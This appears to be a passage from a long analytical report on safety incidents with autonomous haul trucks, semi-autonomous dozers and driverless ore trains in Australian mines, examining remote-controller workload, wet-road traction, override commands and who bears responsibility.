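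The collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland was more dangerous because it involved a person on the ground. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab after the trucks lost communications. While the operator was walking back, the link returned and a truck positioned for loading began to reverse. The operator could not move the excavator's boom in time, and the truck damaged it. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said there was no defect in the equipment. The mining union's safety representative, Jason Hill, called it a failure in safety systems. These two views are also compatible, since equipment can work correctly under a bad restart procedure.

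### What would have changed the outcome

The most direct way to prevent the 2019 near miss would have been a second source of radio coverage. With overlapping antennas on separate power supplies, the failed trailer would probably have needed only a repair. The light vehicles would have kept their links, the trucks would have kept working, and nobody would have walked up to them. A backup radio on each truck would not have helped, because the trucks' own links were working. Better coverage would probably also have prevented the outages at Christmas Creek and Goonyella, but a mine still needs a safe way to deal with the next failure.

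Mode lights alone would not have helped, because the trucks already had them. DMIRS calls for safe states that people can recognise in the field, which takes training as well as lights. If the workers had stopped at a distance and read the lights, they would have known that the trucks could move. A similar display in the control room might have helped more. A message that both trucks were online and waiting for a particular light vehicle would have corrected the mistake before anyone set out.

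A strict rule for approaching trucks would have caught the error even without better displays. Under such a rule, the controller puts the truck into suspended mode before anyone leaves their vehicle, and the worker confirms the mode from the truck's lights. In December 2019, the trucks still had their links, so a command to suspend them should have got through, and if it had, the controller would have known they were not offline. When a truck has lost contact, a worker needs a way to immobilise it from nearby. Mines should not treat the outage as protection, because the link can return at any moment. DMIRS also suggests moving trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody needs to board. Western Australia's 2026 traffic code lists the access and recovery of autonomous vehicles among the risks that a company should assess before it automates.

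At Goonyella, the approach rule would not have applied, because the operator had left a parked excavator and was not approaching a truck. The mine would also have needed a rule for restarts. Hill's proposal that no vehicle should operate while a mineworker is on the ground in the area would have covered this case. To enforce it, a mine would have to keep trucks stopped after an outage until somebody had accounted for everyone nearby. The Queensland inspectorate told mines to review their start-up procedures after communications outages.

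The December sequence would have stopped at its last step if removing a silent vehicle's bubble had required the pit to confirm that nobody was on foot near a stopped truck. DMIRS asks mines to assess the risks wherever staff may override safety controls, but it does not say who should have that power. A single controller probably should not have it alone, because they may be handling dozens of other problems during an outage. Driverless railways face the same difficulty with signalling overrides. ISO 17757 already requires designers to prevent a single human error from causing an unintentional change of mode. In December 2019, one deactivation put two trucks back into autonomous mode with workers beside them, so it is hard to argue that the designers bear no responsibility.

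## What a remote controller can see, and how many machines one person can watch

Even when every radio link is working, a controller knows less about a road than a driver on it, who can feel the wheels slip and see the rain arrive. The controller has a map of the fleet, status messages, sometimes camera pictures, and whatever people in the pit report.

Some of the missing information is hard to replace. An operator of remote-controlled underground loaders at Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the camera picture shook when the bucket reached the ground, which was a useful though unintended signal. The loaders also carry microphones, but the operators leave the sound off because the noise bothers them more than it helps. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard that supervisors who cannot feel the road may let loaders travel at speeds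 that wear the machines out.

### Wet roads

Pascoe and colleagues found that truck drivers at Jimblebar easily noticed heavier rain, slowed down and warned each other about bad stretches of the circuit. A driverless truck has traction control, but otherwise it depends on speed zones, stretches of road where somebody has set a lower limit in the software. Someone in the pit has to notice that a road is wet and tell the control room, where someone has to set the zone. Until then, the trucks keep to the dry-road limit. Under this system, 27% of Jimblebar's driverless truck incidents involved trucks losing traction on wet roads.

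A speed zone works because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a wet downhill ramp, a truck that needs 63 metres to brake to a stop from 40 km/h needs only 16 metres from 20 km/h. A zone imposed late is much less useful, because a truck that is already sliding when it reaches the zone cannot brake properly, and a controller cannot help it.

Many mine roads are wet because water carts spray them to keep the dust down. In February 2016, an autonomous truck approaching an excavator lost traction on a freshly watered road. It left its lane, corrected its path, held the lane for about 45 metres, then left it again. The truck braked heavily, slid about 20 metres and stopped 4 metres outside the lane. In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It came to rest against an earth bank 9 seconds later. The initial investigation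 indicated that someone had overwatered the ramp, and engineers found from the truck's data that it had operated as designed.

That finding does not fully clear the designers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that emergency braking may not be the best response for a truck that is already sliding. But the mine had an easier remedy, since a water cart's driver knows exactly which road is wet. The haulage system also tracks where the cart has been. A mine could ask its supplier for software that automatically slows trucks wherever a cart has just sprayed, so nobody would have to remember to make a call.

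Rain is harder because it can affect the whole pit at once. On 16 March 2019, an empty driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. On impact, the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. ATN reported that BHP told the regulator it had not applied its speed restriction procedures because the weather had changed so suddenly.

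It is uncertain whether a speed zone would have prevented the collision. The empty truck was already moving slowly when it hit, though it may have been going faster before it began to slide. Stopping the fleet would have worked, but somebody would have had to order it before the rain arrived and accept the lost production, knowing the storm might miss the mine. According to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the state's code of practice offered no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather.

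The regulator issued the mine an improvement notice, a formal order to fix a safety shortcoming. The notice required adequate controls at Jimblebar until the department had finished its investigation and reviewed the site's system of work. The regulator's demand that controllers verify local conditions is hard to meet from Perth, where a controller can check a road only by asking someone near it or using an instrument installed there. If the mine has provided neither, it is hard to fault the controller for not knowing the road's condition.

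It is also unclear whether driverless trucks slide more often than crewed ones. Pascoe and colleagues say Jimblebar's driverless trucks left their lanes in new ways and more often, but that evidence comes from one mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say nobody knows how the risks compare in general, though they think an alert, experienced driver would probably have recognised the conditions in time. In February 2020, the year after the Jimblebar incidents, an autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain at a Western Australian open pit.

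### A formula for attention

A controller's attention is also limited, and the number of machines that one controller supervises at a time is called the span of control. The standard estimate of how large it can be comes from Brigham Young University in the United States, where the computer scientists Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues developed it in the early 2000s for people operating several mobile robots. They called the result fan-out:

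number of machines = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without anyone attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a machine runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, dividing the sum of the two times by the interaction time gives (12 + 3) / 3 = 5 machines per operator. The operator helps each of the five in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

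This works only if the machines need help one at a time, and mining machines don't. Suppose each of the five needs help at random, on average once every 15 minutes. While the operator spends 3 minutes on one machine, the other four will make an average of 0.8 calls for help (4 × 3/15). The chance of at least one call before the operator has finished is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, and the chance of two or more is about 19%.

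In a standard queueing model where running times and tasks vary randomly around 12 and 3 minutes, a machine in a group of five waits nearly 4 minutes on average before the operator starts to help it. In a group of three, it waits about 1.4 minutes. Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who studied people supervising several uncrewed aircraft, added waiting time to the original formula, including the time lost when an operator has not noticed that a machine needs help. This lowered their estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle.

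Mines do not appear to have published neglect and interaction times for their machines, so the formula cannot show whether actual spans of control are reasonable. But it can be used in reverse to calculate how much attention each machine could get if the controller did nothing else. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report the spans below.

| Machine | Supervised by one person | Most attention each can get per hour |
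|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About 25 | 2.4 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous dozer | Up to 4 | 15 minutes |
| Drill rig | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Underground loader (Northparkes) | 3 | 20 minutes |

A controller whom Pascoe (2020) interviewed for *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* gave the figure of 25 trucks and called the work relentless. That number may be manageable on a quiet shift, since the trucks need far less help than a loader whose bucket somebody has to fill. But 25 trucks would leave only 2.4 minutes per truck each hour even if the controller had no other duties, so the actual time is well below that.

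Calls from a truck fleet also tend to arrive together. A network outage stops many trucks at once, and a storm can make trucks slide on several roads while the controller is still setting speed zones. The calculation assumes that calls arrive at random, so it is optimistic. Even ordinary radio traffic can overload a controller. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one working through complicated menus to handle a request when a second caller radioed. The controller complained that the callers did not listen to each other and had to ask the second to repeat the message. People in the pit cannot tell whether a controller is busy with a phone call or with someone standing at the desk.

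The formula has a more serious limitation as a guide to safety, because it assumes that a machine that has not requested help does not need any. That is usually true for production, but a machine can drive towards a person while working exactly as instructed.

### Wilpinjong, May 2019

NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes an incident at the Wilpinjong coal mine on 27 May 2019. A trainee in a transportable trailer at the mine was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers, with an experienced operator giving instruction.

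The dozers were pushing waste rock along parallel strips, called slots, with a steep rock face behind them. A crewed excavator was clearing loose rock from the face. A bank of earth was supposed to separate the excavator from the dozers, and under the procedure no crewed machine should work in an active slot. After a meal break at about 12.30 pm, the excavator operator, the trainee and the trainer discussed the rest of the shift, but not where each dozer was working. The excavator operator believed all three dozers had moved to the southern end, but one was still running in slot 16, further north.

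The excavator worked south behind the bank until the bank ended, then moved into slot 16, facing away from the dozer working there. Heaped earth had hidden that dozer from the excavator's operator. The trainee had been watching a second dozer. When a third stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it and started fault-finding. At about 1.40 pm, the dozer in slot 16 finished a push, reversed to start another and hit the excavator.

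The first impact pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the rock face. The dozer kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. Its tracks then lost their grip, and after five seconds of slipping the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator tried to radio the control room, could not get through because of other radio traffic, and changed channels. By the time the operator reached the trainee, the dozer had stopped. The operator was not hurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

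The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from the dozer they had selected, which was the faulty one. A small side panel showed two views from each of the other dozers, so the dozer in slot 16 appeared only as small pictures among several that needed no action. A wider camera view of the whole area should have been available, but nobody had reset those cameras, and their pictures had to share a display with another program.

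The map could not have warned the trainee either. The excavator did not carry the dozers' positioning system, and its own was out of order because of a damaged sensor. The software therefore treated the slot as empty, so the dozers did not stop and no alarm sounded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it understandable that the trainee did not foresee the collision. The available information was not in a form that somebody fault-finding on another machine could use. A more experienced supervisor would have had the same screens, and the trainer in the trailer did not prevent the collision.

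The mine raised the number of semi-autonomous dozers one operator supervised from one in 2015 to three in 2017 and four in 2018. The investigators found that the risk assessment had not considered whether more dozers, moving more often, required extra safety controls. On the day of the collision, the fourth dozer was in maintenance, but the day was unusually busy. There were at least five remote-control movements between 6.30 am and 1.30 pm, and these frequent movements made the bank of earth an unreliable barrier.

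The same assessment had identified collision avoidance technology as a possible control for crewed equipment, but the mine decided that it was not reasonably practicable. After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that alerts at 25 metres and stops a dozer at 20. It also gave workers portable devices that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. The earlier decision may have been reasonable, because products and prices change, but the mine had relied on an earth bank and a conversation when it knew of a stronger control. The excavator operator's wrong assumption started the final sequence, but the investigators also listed supervisors' failures to notice the missing bank and to ensure that workers had the right training. The trainee, who was attending to a faulty dozer, seems the least reasonable person to blame.

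### Alarms, trust and fading skill

Alarms are meant to draw a controller's attention to the right machine, but poor alarms can draw it away. When Northparkes introduced semi-autonomous loaders, the system generated many fault messages that mattered to the engineers setting it up but not to the operators, who had to acknowledge every one. Operators became so used to this that at least one failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences. The designers then cut the number of alarms.

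With fewer alarms, operators depend more on the ones that remain. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, a University of Queensland study by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas for the World Mining Congress, looked at how operators use alarms. The wider project covers loaders, trucks, drills and coal-cutting equipment in Australia and Chile, but the detailed results come from one underground mine in Australia that began automating its loaders in 2022. The researchers visited in February 2024, observed work for three days and interviewed ten people, five of them control room operators.

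The operators relied on the system to highlight every abnormal situation, but they did not all report the same alerts. Most recognised camera and sensor faults, while some did not mention environmental conditions. They could not see the road well enough to prevent the tyres from slipping, so the mine added a camera at the back of the loader. Shift handovers were short and varied between operators. One operator thought the mental effort was much the same as driving a loader, while another found the control room harder because it was difficult to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. Some felt isolated, partly because the crew underground worked a different shift.

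Five operators at one mine are too few to show how common any of this is. But it is worrying that operators trust the alerts while knowing unevenly what they cover, because they may take no alert to mean the road is fine when no sensor is checking it.

People in the pit can also trust the machines too much. In the January 2018 incident, a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a turning truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it hard to believe that the light vehicle's driver failed to notice a haul truck at that distance, and think it more likely that the driver counted on the truck to stop. It did stop, but on a wet road it might not have.

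Fatigue in truck control rooms seems to come more from overwork than from boredom. Chirgwin (2021) observed controllers in several control rooms and talked to them informally. Some worked beyond their 12-hour shifts, and it was not uncommon for one to go six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could take over. Controllers with experience of crewed mines had expected automation to make their jobs easier but found that it made them harder. Mines struggle to recruit and keep controllers, so those who stay have more work and are more likely to burn out and leave. This evidence predates the large growth in fleets since 2021, and it is unclear whether staffing has caught up.

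There is less evidence of lost manual skill for trucks than for drills. In February 2018, a worker inspecting an autonomous truck drove it a short distance manually and parked it, and it rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say a loss of driving skill may have been the cause, but a driver who had lost no skill could have made the same mistake.

Controllers seldom drive, so knowledge of the mine matters more for them. At one underground metal mine, control room staff talk of doing "a number 22", which means trying to fill a 22nd wagon on a train that has 21. Inexperienced operators are more likely to make such mistakes, and staff there worry about what will happen when colleagues who once worked underground retire. Marcelo Castillo, a BHP director in Chile, said that training a control room operator used to take six years and now takes six months, according to InvestChile's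 *Integrated operations centers*. Simulators may explain some of the reduction, and the job may now be narrower, but six months leaves little time to learn how rain affects a particular pit.

### What would help

Better displays are the cheapest remedy and have worked well where sensors already collect the information. The Northparkes loaders kept hitting tunnel walls under remote control, although their laser scanners could detect the walls. After operators suggested using the scanners, the designers made the display change colour as a loader came close to a wall and added automatic braking. They also added a wheel-slip sensor and showed its readings on a diagram of the loader. Wilpinjong fitted a dedicated screen for the wide camera view and added the cameras to its pre-start checks. These changes are sensible, but they still depend on someone looking at the right moment. The automatic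 stop at 20 metres is a much better safeguard because it works while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. A better display would not have helped with an excavator whose position the system did not have.

Staffing limits are useful if they rest on what people can sustain. Northparkes let its crews decide, and they found that one person could run four loaders but that this was too tiring, so they judged three best. For trucks, a fixed limit would have to include cover for breaks, which Chirgwin found missing. A limit would not have prevented the March 2019 collision, because a controller with 15 trucks would have known no more about the rain than one with 25. Mines also need a rule that lets controllers slow or park part of the fleet as soon as calls start piling up, without having to justify the lost production afterwards. Managers who increase the number of machines per controller should have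 to record why they think one person can still supervise them, because otherwise investigations tend to go no further than the controller.

A counterpart at the mine would do more for wet roads. On each shift, a named person would be able to see the conditions and have the authority to set a speed zone directly, or to have the control room set one without argument. Field workers already report wet roads, but expecting somebody to call is weaker than making it one person's job. Some mines have instead kept the whole control room close. One put its loader control room underground, where staff found it easier to stay in touch with the rest of the crew, though others chose the surface or a city to save travel.

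Regular time on site helps controllers keep knowledge of the mine that they would otherwise gradually lose. At an automated underground coal mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, miners alternate between shifts underground and shifts in the surface control room. This keeps their knowledge current and shares out the sedentary work, but there will be fewer underground shifts as automation removes more of those jobs. A controller in Perth would have to fly to the Pilbara, and some took the job because they could not do that. Mines could recruit some controllers from the field instead. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 of its own employees for its new haulage system and transferred 80, who trained on simulators for graded certificates. For controllers hired in the city, a few weeks in the pit before they start and a visit every wet season would be a reasonable minimum.

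## Driverless ore trains and the override that reached the wrong train

An ore train cannot swerve, and a loaded Rio Tinto train needs 700 metres or more to stop, according to *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022), a talk by one of the company's signalling engineers. At night, a driver would rarely see an unlit wagon from that far away, so railways divide the line into sections, normally let only one train at a time into each, and give every train a movement authority, which is the signalling system's permission to travel up to a given point.

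When a train breaks down, another train has to enter the occupied section to fetch it, which requires a command that overrides the usual rule. According to the union that represents the railway's workers, controllers in Perth sent that command to the wrong train in May 2024.

### How a train gets its route and its limits

In Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system, a train controller in Perth sets the route, and computers in the control room and on the locomotive then run the train, according to Sneider in the trade publication *Progressive Railroading*. Jackson, who interviewed Rio Tinto's Shaun Robertson for *Railway Gazette International* in 2019, describes the system's parts in more detail.

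Several systems work together to keep the trains apart. Interlockings prevent a controller from setting two routes that conflict. In the control room, a computer called the Vital Safety Server manages train movements together with radio block centres, which send each train a movement authority that sets how far it may go. On board, the automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with its authority and brakes if the train is about to exceed it.

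A separate Automation Server runs the automatic driving from Perth, and a computer on the locomotive works the throttle and brakes. The computer follows a program called the Driving Strategy Engine, which applies the best techniques of different drivers to each stretch of line. This has made running times much more regular. On one section that takes about 25 minutes, times varied by about 5 minutes either way with human drivers and vary by 30 seconds with the software.

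Hitachi Rail, which supplied the signalling, based AutoHaul on Level 2 of the European Train Control System, an international signalling standard (Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*). Another supplier, Siemens Mobility (2018), says that under this standard the control system monitors the train's permitted speed and how far it is authorised to travel, even when software is driving. The driving software can therefore handle a train badly, but it should not be able to run one train into another. For two trains to collide, the signalling has to lose track of a train, the brakes have to fail, or someone has to authorise a train to enter an occupied section.

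A locomotive can run in four modes. In two, a driver works the controls, with or without advice from the software. In attended mode, the software drives and a driver on board can intervene. In autonomous mode, the cab is empty. Rio Tinto keeps rapid-response teams of drivers around the network to go out to trains that have stopped on the main line.

### What protects a train between crossings

AutoHaul's most elaborate protection against obstacles is at level crossings. Hughes counted 47 public crossings with warning equipment on the driverless part of the network in 2022. Laser scanners check each one for obstacles, and cameras switch on as a train approaches. If the scanners detect something, the system shortens the train's movement authority so that it ends before the crossing, and the train brakes. The train gets a new authority once the obstruction has gone.

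According to Hughes, one train stopped about 55 metres short of a crossing because a truck had stayed on it too long. Another braked automatically when a vehicle drove round the barriers. Wildlife, vegetation, dust, sunlight and the crossings' own reflective barriers all make scanning harder. The scanners also cannot prevent a collision with a vehicle that enters the crossing just as the train arrives.

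Away from the crossings, a driverless train has much less help detecting obstacles. Each locomotive carries a collision detector, which registers impacts but does not look ahead. After an impact, a controller reviews the video and decides whether the train may continue. In 2022, Hughes listed among future plans a camera system that could recognise people and vehicles on the track. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) describes a Rio Tinto feasibility study of such cameras, and a plan for track devices that would make driverless trains sound their horns before reaching a worksite.

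Controllers in Perth have live video from the locomotives, but to prevent a collision using it, one of them would have to be watching the right train out of about 50 and spot the obstacle while there was still room to stop. On the open line, the movement authority is therefore almost the only protection a driverless train has, so any command that overrides it is dangerous.

### The on-site override

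The Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024), the workers' account of the collision, gives the fullest public description of this command. A controller sends the on-site override to a recovery locomotive so that it can move up to a disabled train. The override is meant for attended trains, whose drivers can stop them. The driver has to talk to the lead shunter, who directs the coupling, and stop short of the protected area around the crew. Rio Tinto had recently introduced the override, after a collision at Marandoo, elsewhere on its network, to prevent recovery locomotives from hitting the trains they had come to fetch.

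The name may be a variant of On Sight, a standard mode in the European Train Control System. It allows a train to enter a section that another train occupies, at low speed, and makes the driver responsible for stopping short of any obstacle. The train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the change. If Rio Tinto's override works in a similar way, it relies on the person in the cab, instead of the signalling system, to keep trains apart, so nobody does that job when the cab is empty.

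### The night of 12 May 2024

The times below are the union's, and the last two are approximate.

| Time | What happened, by the union's account |
|---|---|
| 8.05 pm, Sunday | A driverless train with 240 loaded cars, heading north through the Chichester Ranges, broke apart between the 18th and 19th cars. The last 222 cars stayed on the line. |
| Later that evening | Drivers set out from depots at 7 Mile and Emu, and another left Cape Lambert with three relief locomotives. Drivers took the front part of the broken train away. |
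| No time given | The relief locomotives waited at Emu for an on-site override. Workers gathered at the northern end of the stranded cars to couple them up. |
| About 12.10 am, Monday | A mayday on the radio warned the Emu crew of a potential collision. Six workers were at the northern end, two of them on the train. The two got off. |
| About 12.23 am | A loaded driverless train from the south hit the rear of the 222 cars. Its three locomotives and a number of cars derailed. |

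The union blames AutoHaul for the original breakdown as well. It says the software applied too much power as the train went over the top of a hill, and that trains often break apart there if handled poorly. ONRSR initially blamed a mechanical failure. Both may be right, since a worn coupling breaks under less force than a sound one.

Accounts also conflict over which train hit the other. On the day of the collision, ONRSR told Reuters that the recovery train had reportedly run into the train it was sent to recover, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. The union's version is more plausible, because Rio Tinto itself said that an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons and that nobody was in the vicinity. That would be a strange thing to say if a recovery locomotive with a driver on board had crashed.

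The 13 minutes between the mayday and the collision are the hardest part of the account to explain. Even at 20 km/h, a train covers more than 4 kilometres in that time, several times the 700 metres Hughes gives as the stopping distance. AutoHaul can shorten a moving train's authority, as it does at level crossings, so in principle someone in Perth could have stopped this one.

The union's times may be wrong, and the warning may have come much later. The person who gave it may not have known which train was the danger, since the workers themselves thought it might concern the relief locomotive. Or somebody may have tried to stop the train and the command did not work. Rio Tinto's signalling records should show which of these happened, and the answer matters a great deal for blame. Sending a command to the wrong train is an easy mistake, but failing to stop the dangerous one with several minutes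 to act would need a much better explanation.

### Why neither safeguard worked

The union says a supervisor has to check and approve any override a controller issues. No public account establishes whether the supervisor did so that night. If they did, the mistake may have been hard to spot. Both people knew that a recovery was under way and that an override was due, so a supervisor thinking about whether the override was justified could easily have missed that it was addressed to the wrong train.

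A check like this is much stronger when the person checking has information the controller lacks. The driver of the relief locomotive, for example, was waiting for the override and would have known it had not arrived. If the controller had to get that driver's confirmation by radio, an override sent elsewhere would be discovered within a minute or so. Some driverless trains might still be travelling towards the stranded cars by then, but there would usually be time to stop them.

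In June 2026 the Canadian Transportation Safety Board criticised such checks more generally, after investigating a near-collision between two commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario. A crew had missed a stop signal, and the trains, carrying about 400 passengers, stopped some 170 metres apart. The board had looked into eight similar incidents since 2023, and said they showed "the limits of administrative defences that rely on consistent human compliance", according to CityNews' *Human error almost led to ‘catastrophic’ 2024 crash involving 2 GO Trains* (2026). The board wants automatic systems that stop a train when the crew does not. Rio Tinto's railway already has one, but the override let people bypass it, with a supervisor's approval as the protection against mistakes.

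The other safeguard depended on a driver. According to the union, a driver who receives the override has 30 seconds to respond before the train brakes. A driver on the loaded train would have known at once that something was wrong, because they were hauling ore to the port, not rescuing anybody. That knowledge might have been more useful than the driver's eyesight, given the distance the train needed to stop.

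Nobody was in the cab to respond, so one would expect the train to brake after 30 seconds. It evidently did not, and the union does not explain why. The countdown may run only when a driver has taken charge of the train. If so, the designers gave driverless trains no equivalent safeguard.

The union understands that the override should never go to a train in autonomous mode. If so, the obvious remedy is for the software to block it from those trains. This seems a fairly simple check to add, because AutoHaul must already distinguish the trains it drives from those people drive. The check would work however busy the controller was and whatever the supervisor had assumed. Whether Rio Tinto or its supplier considered such a check when they designed the override is not public, and it is one of the most important things to find out.

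It is also unclear what happened to the crew's protection. Jackson reports that Rio Tinto's track workers have had electronic protection for 20 years, and that AutoHaul incorporates it, with satellite positioning as a second way to track trains and staff. The workers may have set up this protection only around themselves, at the northern end, or it may have covered the whole stranded train, in which case the override presumably defeated it.

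The union says the collision was not the error of a single controller, which is convincing if its account is accurate. On that account, the controller's slip could do no harm unless a supervisor approved it, the software accepted it for an empty train, and the train carried on without a response. The controller would be answerable for the slip, but the supervisor, the designers and the managers who introduced the override controlled the other conditions. However, all of this relies on the account of one side in a safety dispute with an employer.

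### Rio Tinto's position and the missing findings

Rio Tinto said there were no people in the vicinity and no injuries, which the Mining and Energy Union called untrue. The union's first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore train* (2024), reported five workers at the broken-down train, and the fuller account three days later reported six.

A full train is 2.4 kilometres long, so the 222 cars stretched for a little over 2 kilometres, and the workers at the northern end were about that far from the impact. Rio Tinto's statement is defensible if "the vicinity" means the point of collision, but it was still misleading because it left out a crew working on the train that was hit. The workers could have been anywhere along that train, since a train can part at any coupling. But the union's description of six workers who "narrowly escaped" is hard to reconcile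 with its own timeline, in which they had 13 minutes' warning and were 2 kilometres away.

On 24 July 2026, a recovery crew at Impala Platinum's mines in Rustenburg, South Africa, was putting a derailed wagon back on the track underground when a second locomotive hit the stationary one. The accident was fatal. The locomotives had sensors that should have cut their drive when they came close to each other, according to Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026). The company stopped its entire Rustenburg operation for several days, and its spokesman said investigators would check whether staff had maintained the systems and started them correctly.

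Rio Tinto also said that its reviews since the collision had left it confident that the signalling system, AutoHaul and its operating procedures were safe. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) carried this statement alongside a report from the *Australian Financial Review* that the company had suspended the on-site override while the investigation continued. A careful company would suspend a procedure that might have caused a collision before knowing whether it had, so the union went too far in taking the suspension as tacit confirmation of its case. But Rio Tinto's confidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers a railway that was running without that procedure. Mining Monthly's *Latest Pilbara train crash* reported that the company rejected the union's claims.

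The railway had fully reopened by the weekend after the collision. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reported that Rio Tinto promised to cooperate with ONRSR and carry out any recommendations. It also said this was the company's third derailment in the Pilbara within twelve months, after an empty driverless train derailed near Dampier in February 2024 and a similar incident near Karratha in June 2023.

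ONRSR, which had accredited AutoHaul in 2018, said its early enquiries focused on the area's signalling systems and on whether staff had followed them. More than two years after the collision, it appears to have published no findings, and there is no sign of charges. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which publishes detailed reports on the accidents it investigates, did not pursue this one, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The public therefore has no official answer on whether an override went to the wrong train, who sent and approved it, or why nobody stopped the train after the mayday.

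### A controller who could not check: Oonoomurra, 2022

The ATSB did investigate a collision between two crewed ore trains at Oonoomurra, near Cloncurry in Queensland, on 17 August 2022. The controller there had no way to get the correct information, whereas in the Pilbara case, if the union is right, controllers overrode a system that had it.

The line there is a single track with short double sections, called stations, where trains can pass each other. It has no signals to show where trains are. A driver and the network controller in Townsville exchange number codes by radio to pass "ownership" of a section of track from one to the other. Once a driver hands a section back, the controller can give it to the next train.

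According to the ATSB's *Collision between Aurizon train 9M48 and Qube train 9277* (2026), the driver of a loaded eastbound train run by the freight company Qube stopped about 317 metres short of the far end of the station. The driver was worried about overrunning the limit and mentioned glare from the rising sun, although sunrise was more than half an hour away. The driver could not see the rear of the train from the cab, but saw cars using a level crossing behind it and concluded that the train had cleared the single track. But the crossing was about 200 metres outside the station, and the last 85 metres of the train were still on the single track.

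The driver told the controller that the train was clear and handed back the section. The controller then authorised a westbound train, run by another company, Aurizon, to run through the station without stopping. Its driver thought the Qube train had stopped early but assumed it was shorter than usual. The Aurizon train was doing 23 km/h when it rounded a curve and its driver saw the wagons. It braked for about 30 metres and hit them at about 17 km/h. The locomotive rolled onto its side, and two passers-by lifted the driver out through a window with minor injuries.

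The controller followed the procedure. The ATSB found that the system gave controllers limited means to verify that a released section was clear, and it recorded this as a formal safety issue for Queensland Rail, which manages the line. Neither the controller's workstation nor the driver's raised an alarm, because each compared only the locomotive's position with the section it was supposed to be in.

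The workstation had enough information to detect the mistake. It received the locomotive's GPS position and held the length of the train, which it used only to check that the train would fit in the station. The station is 1,033 metres long, and the locomotive had stopped 317 metres from the far end, leaving 716 metres of the station behind the front of the train. The recorded length of the train was 824 metres, so by this calculation 108 metres of it were still outside the station. The real figure was slightly lower because the recorded length includes an allowance for slack. GPS errors of a few metres would not have changed the conclusion that the train was only partly inside.

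The Qube train's second driver was also uneasy about the stopping place, but asked whether the train was clear only after the first driver had released the section, and did not insist on moving forward. The locomotive had a distance counter that could have shown whether the train was clear, but the driver had never learned to use that model, and Qube's training had not checked this. A second person who sees the same view and hears a confident answer is a weak safeguard, and a supervisor approving an override in Perth is most likely to be weak in the same way.

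An almost identical collision had happened at Oonoomurra on 27 February 2018. A train stopped there with its last wagon still on the single line, and an oncoming train hit it after the controller extended the oncoming train's authority. According to the ATSB's account of that accident, a faulty distance counter had misled the stopped train's driver. Queensland Rail therefore had clear evidence, four years before the second collision, that a driver could release an occupied section without the controller knowing. It is more answerable than the controller on duty in 2022, though the crew's mistake came first and the ATSB says its findings do not apportion blame.

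After the 2022 collision, Queensland Rail asked Qube in writing to show that its safety measures worked, and Qube replied that they did. Queensland Rail is also installing an alarm that warns the controller if a set of points has not returned to its normal position within five minutes, and it is planning sensors and cameras to show whether the track is clear where the lines meet. Oonoomurra is one of the trial sites, and the work there is due to finish by 30 June 2027, more than nine years after the first collision.

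## How maintenance is scheduled and postponed

Most delays in maintaining mining machines are far shorter than Queensland Rail's nine years. For example, a haul truck may be due for a new part at 500 hours, but somebody lets it run to 600 because the excavator is short of trucks. A decision to run a machine past the date or condition at which maintenance was due is called a deferral. Mines make such decisions constantly, and many are sensible.

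Postponing maintenance is riskier on driverless machines because supervisors in a control room can't feel the brakes pull or hear a bearing grind, as a driver might. In Western Australia's public summaries up to 2021, failed mechanical or electrical parts caused as many driverless truck incidents as loss of traction did. Mines therefore rely on condition monitoring, judging the state of a part from readings such as temperature and vibration while the machine works.

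### From a sensor reading to a work order

Suppose a bearing on one of Rio Tinto's driverless locomotives starts to overheat. A sensor measures the temperature, and software compares it with a limit and raises an alarm. Nobody signs anything at this point, though an engineer must have chosen the limit.

The people who interpret the readings may not work for the mining company. Some of Rio Tinto's ore cars carry instruments that a Monash University institute designed and installed. The institute will also analyse the data to guide maintenance planning, according to the university's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research*. Under an older five-year contract, the locomotive maker GE supplied fault analysis and maintenance advice for a fixed monthly fee. An adviser's responsibility for a missed fault will depend partly on what the contract required it to look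 for.

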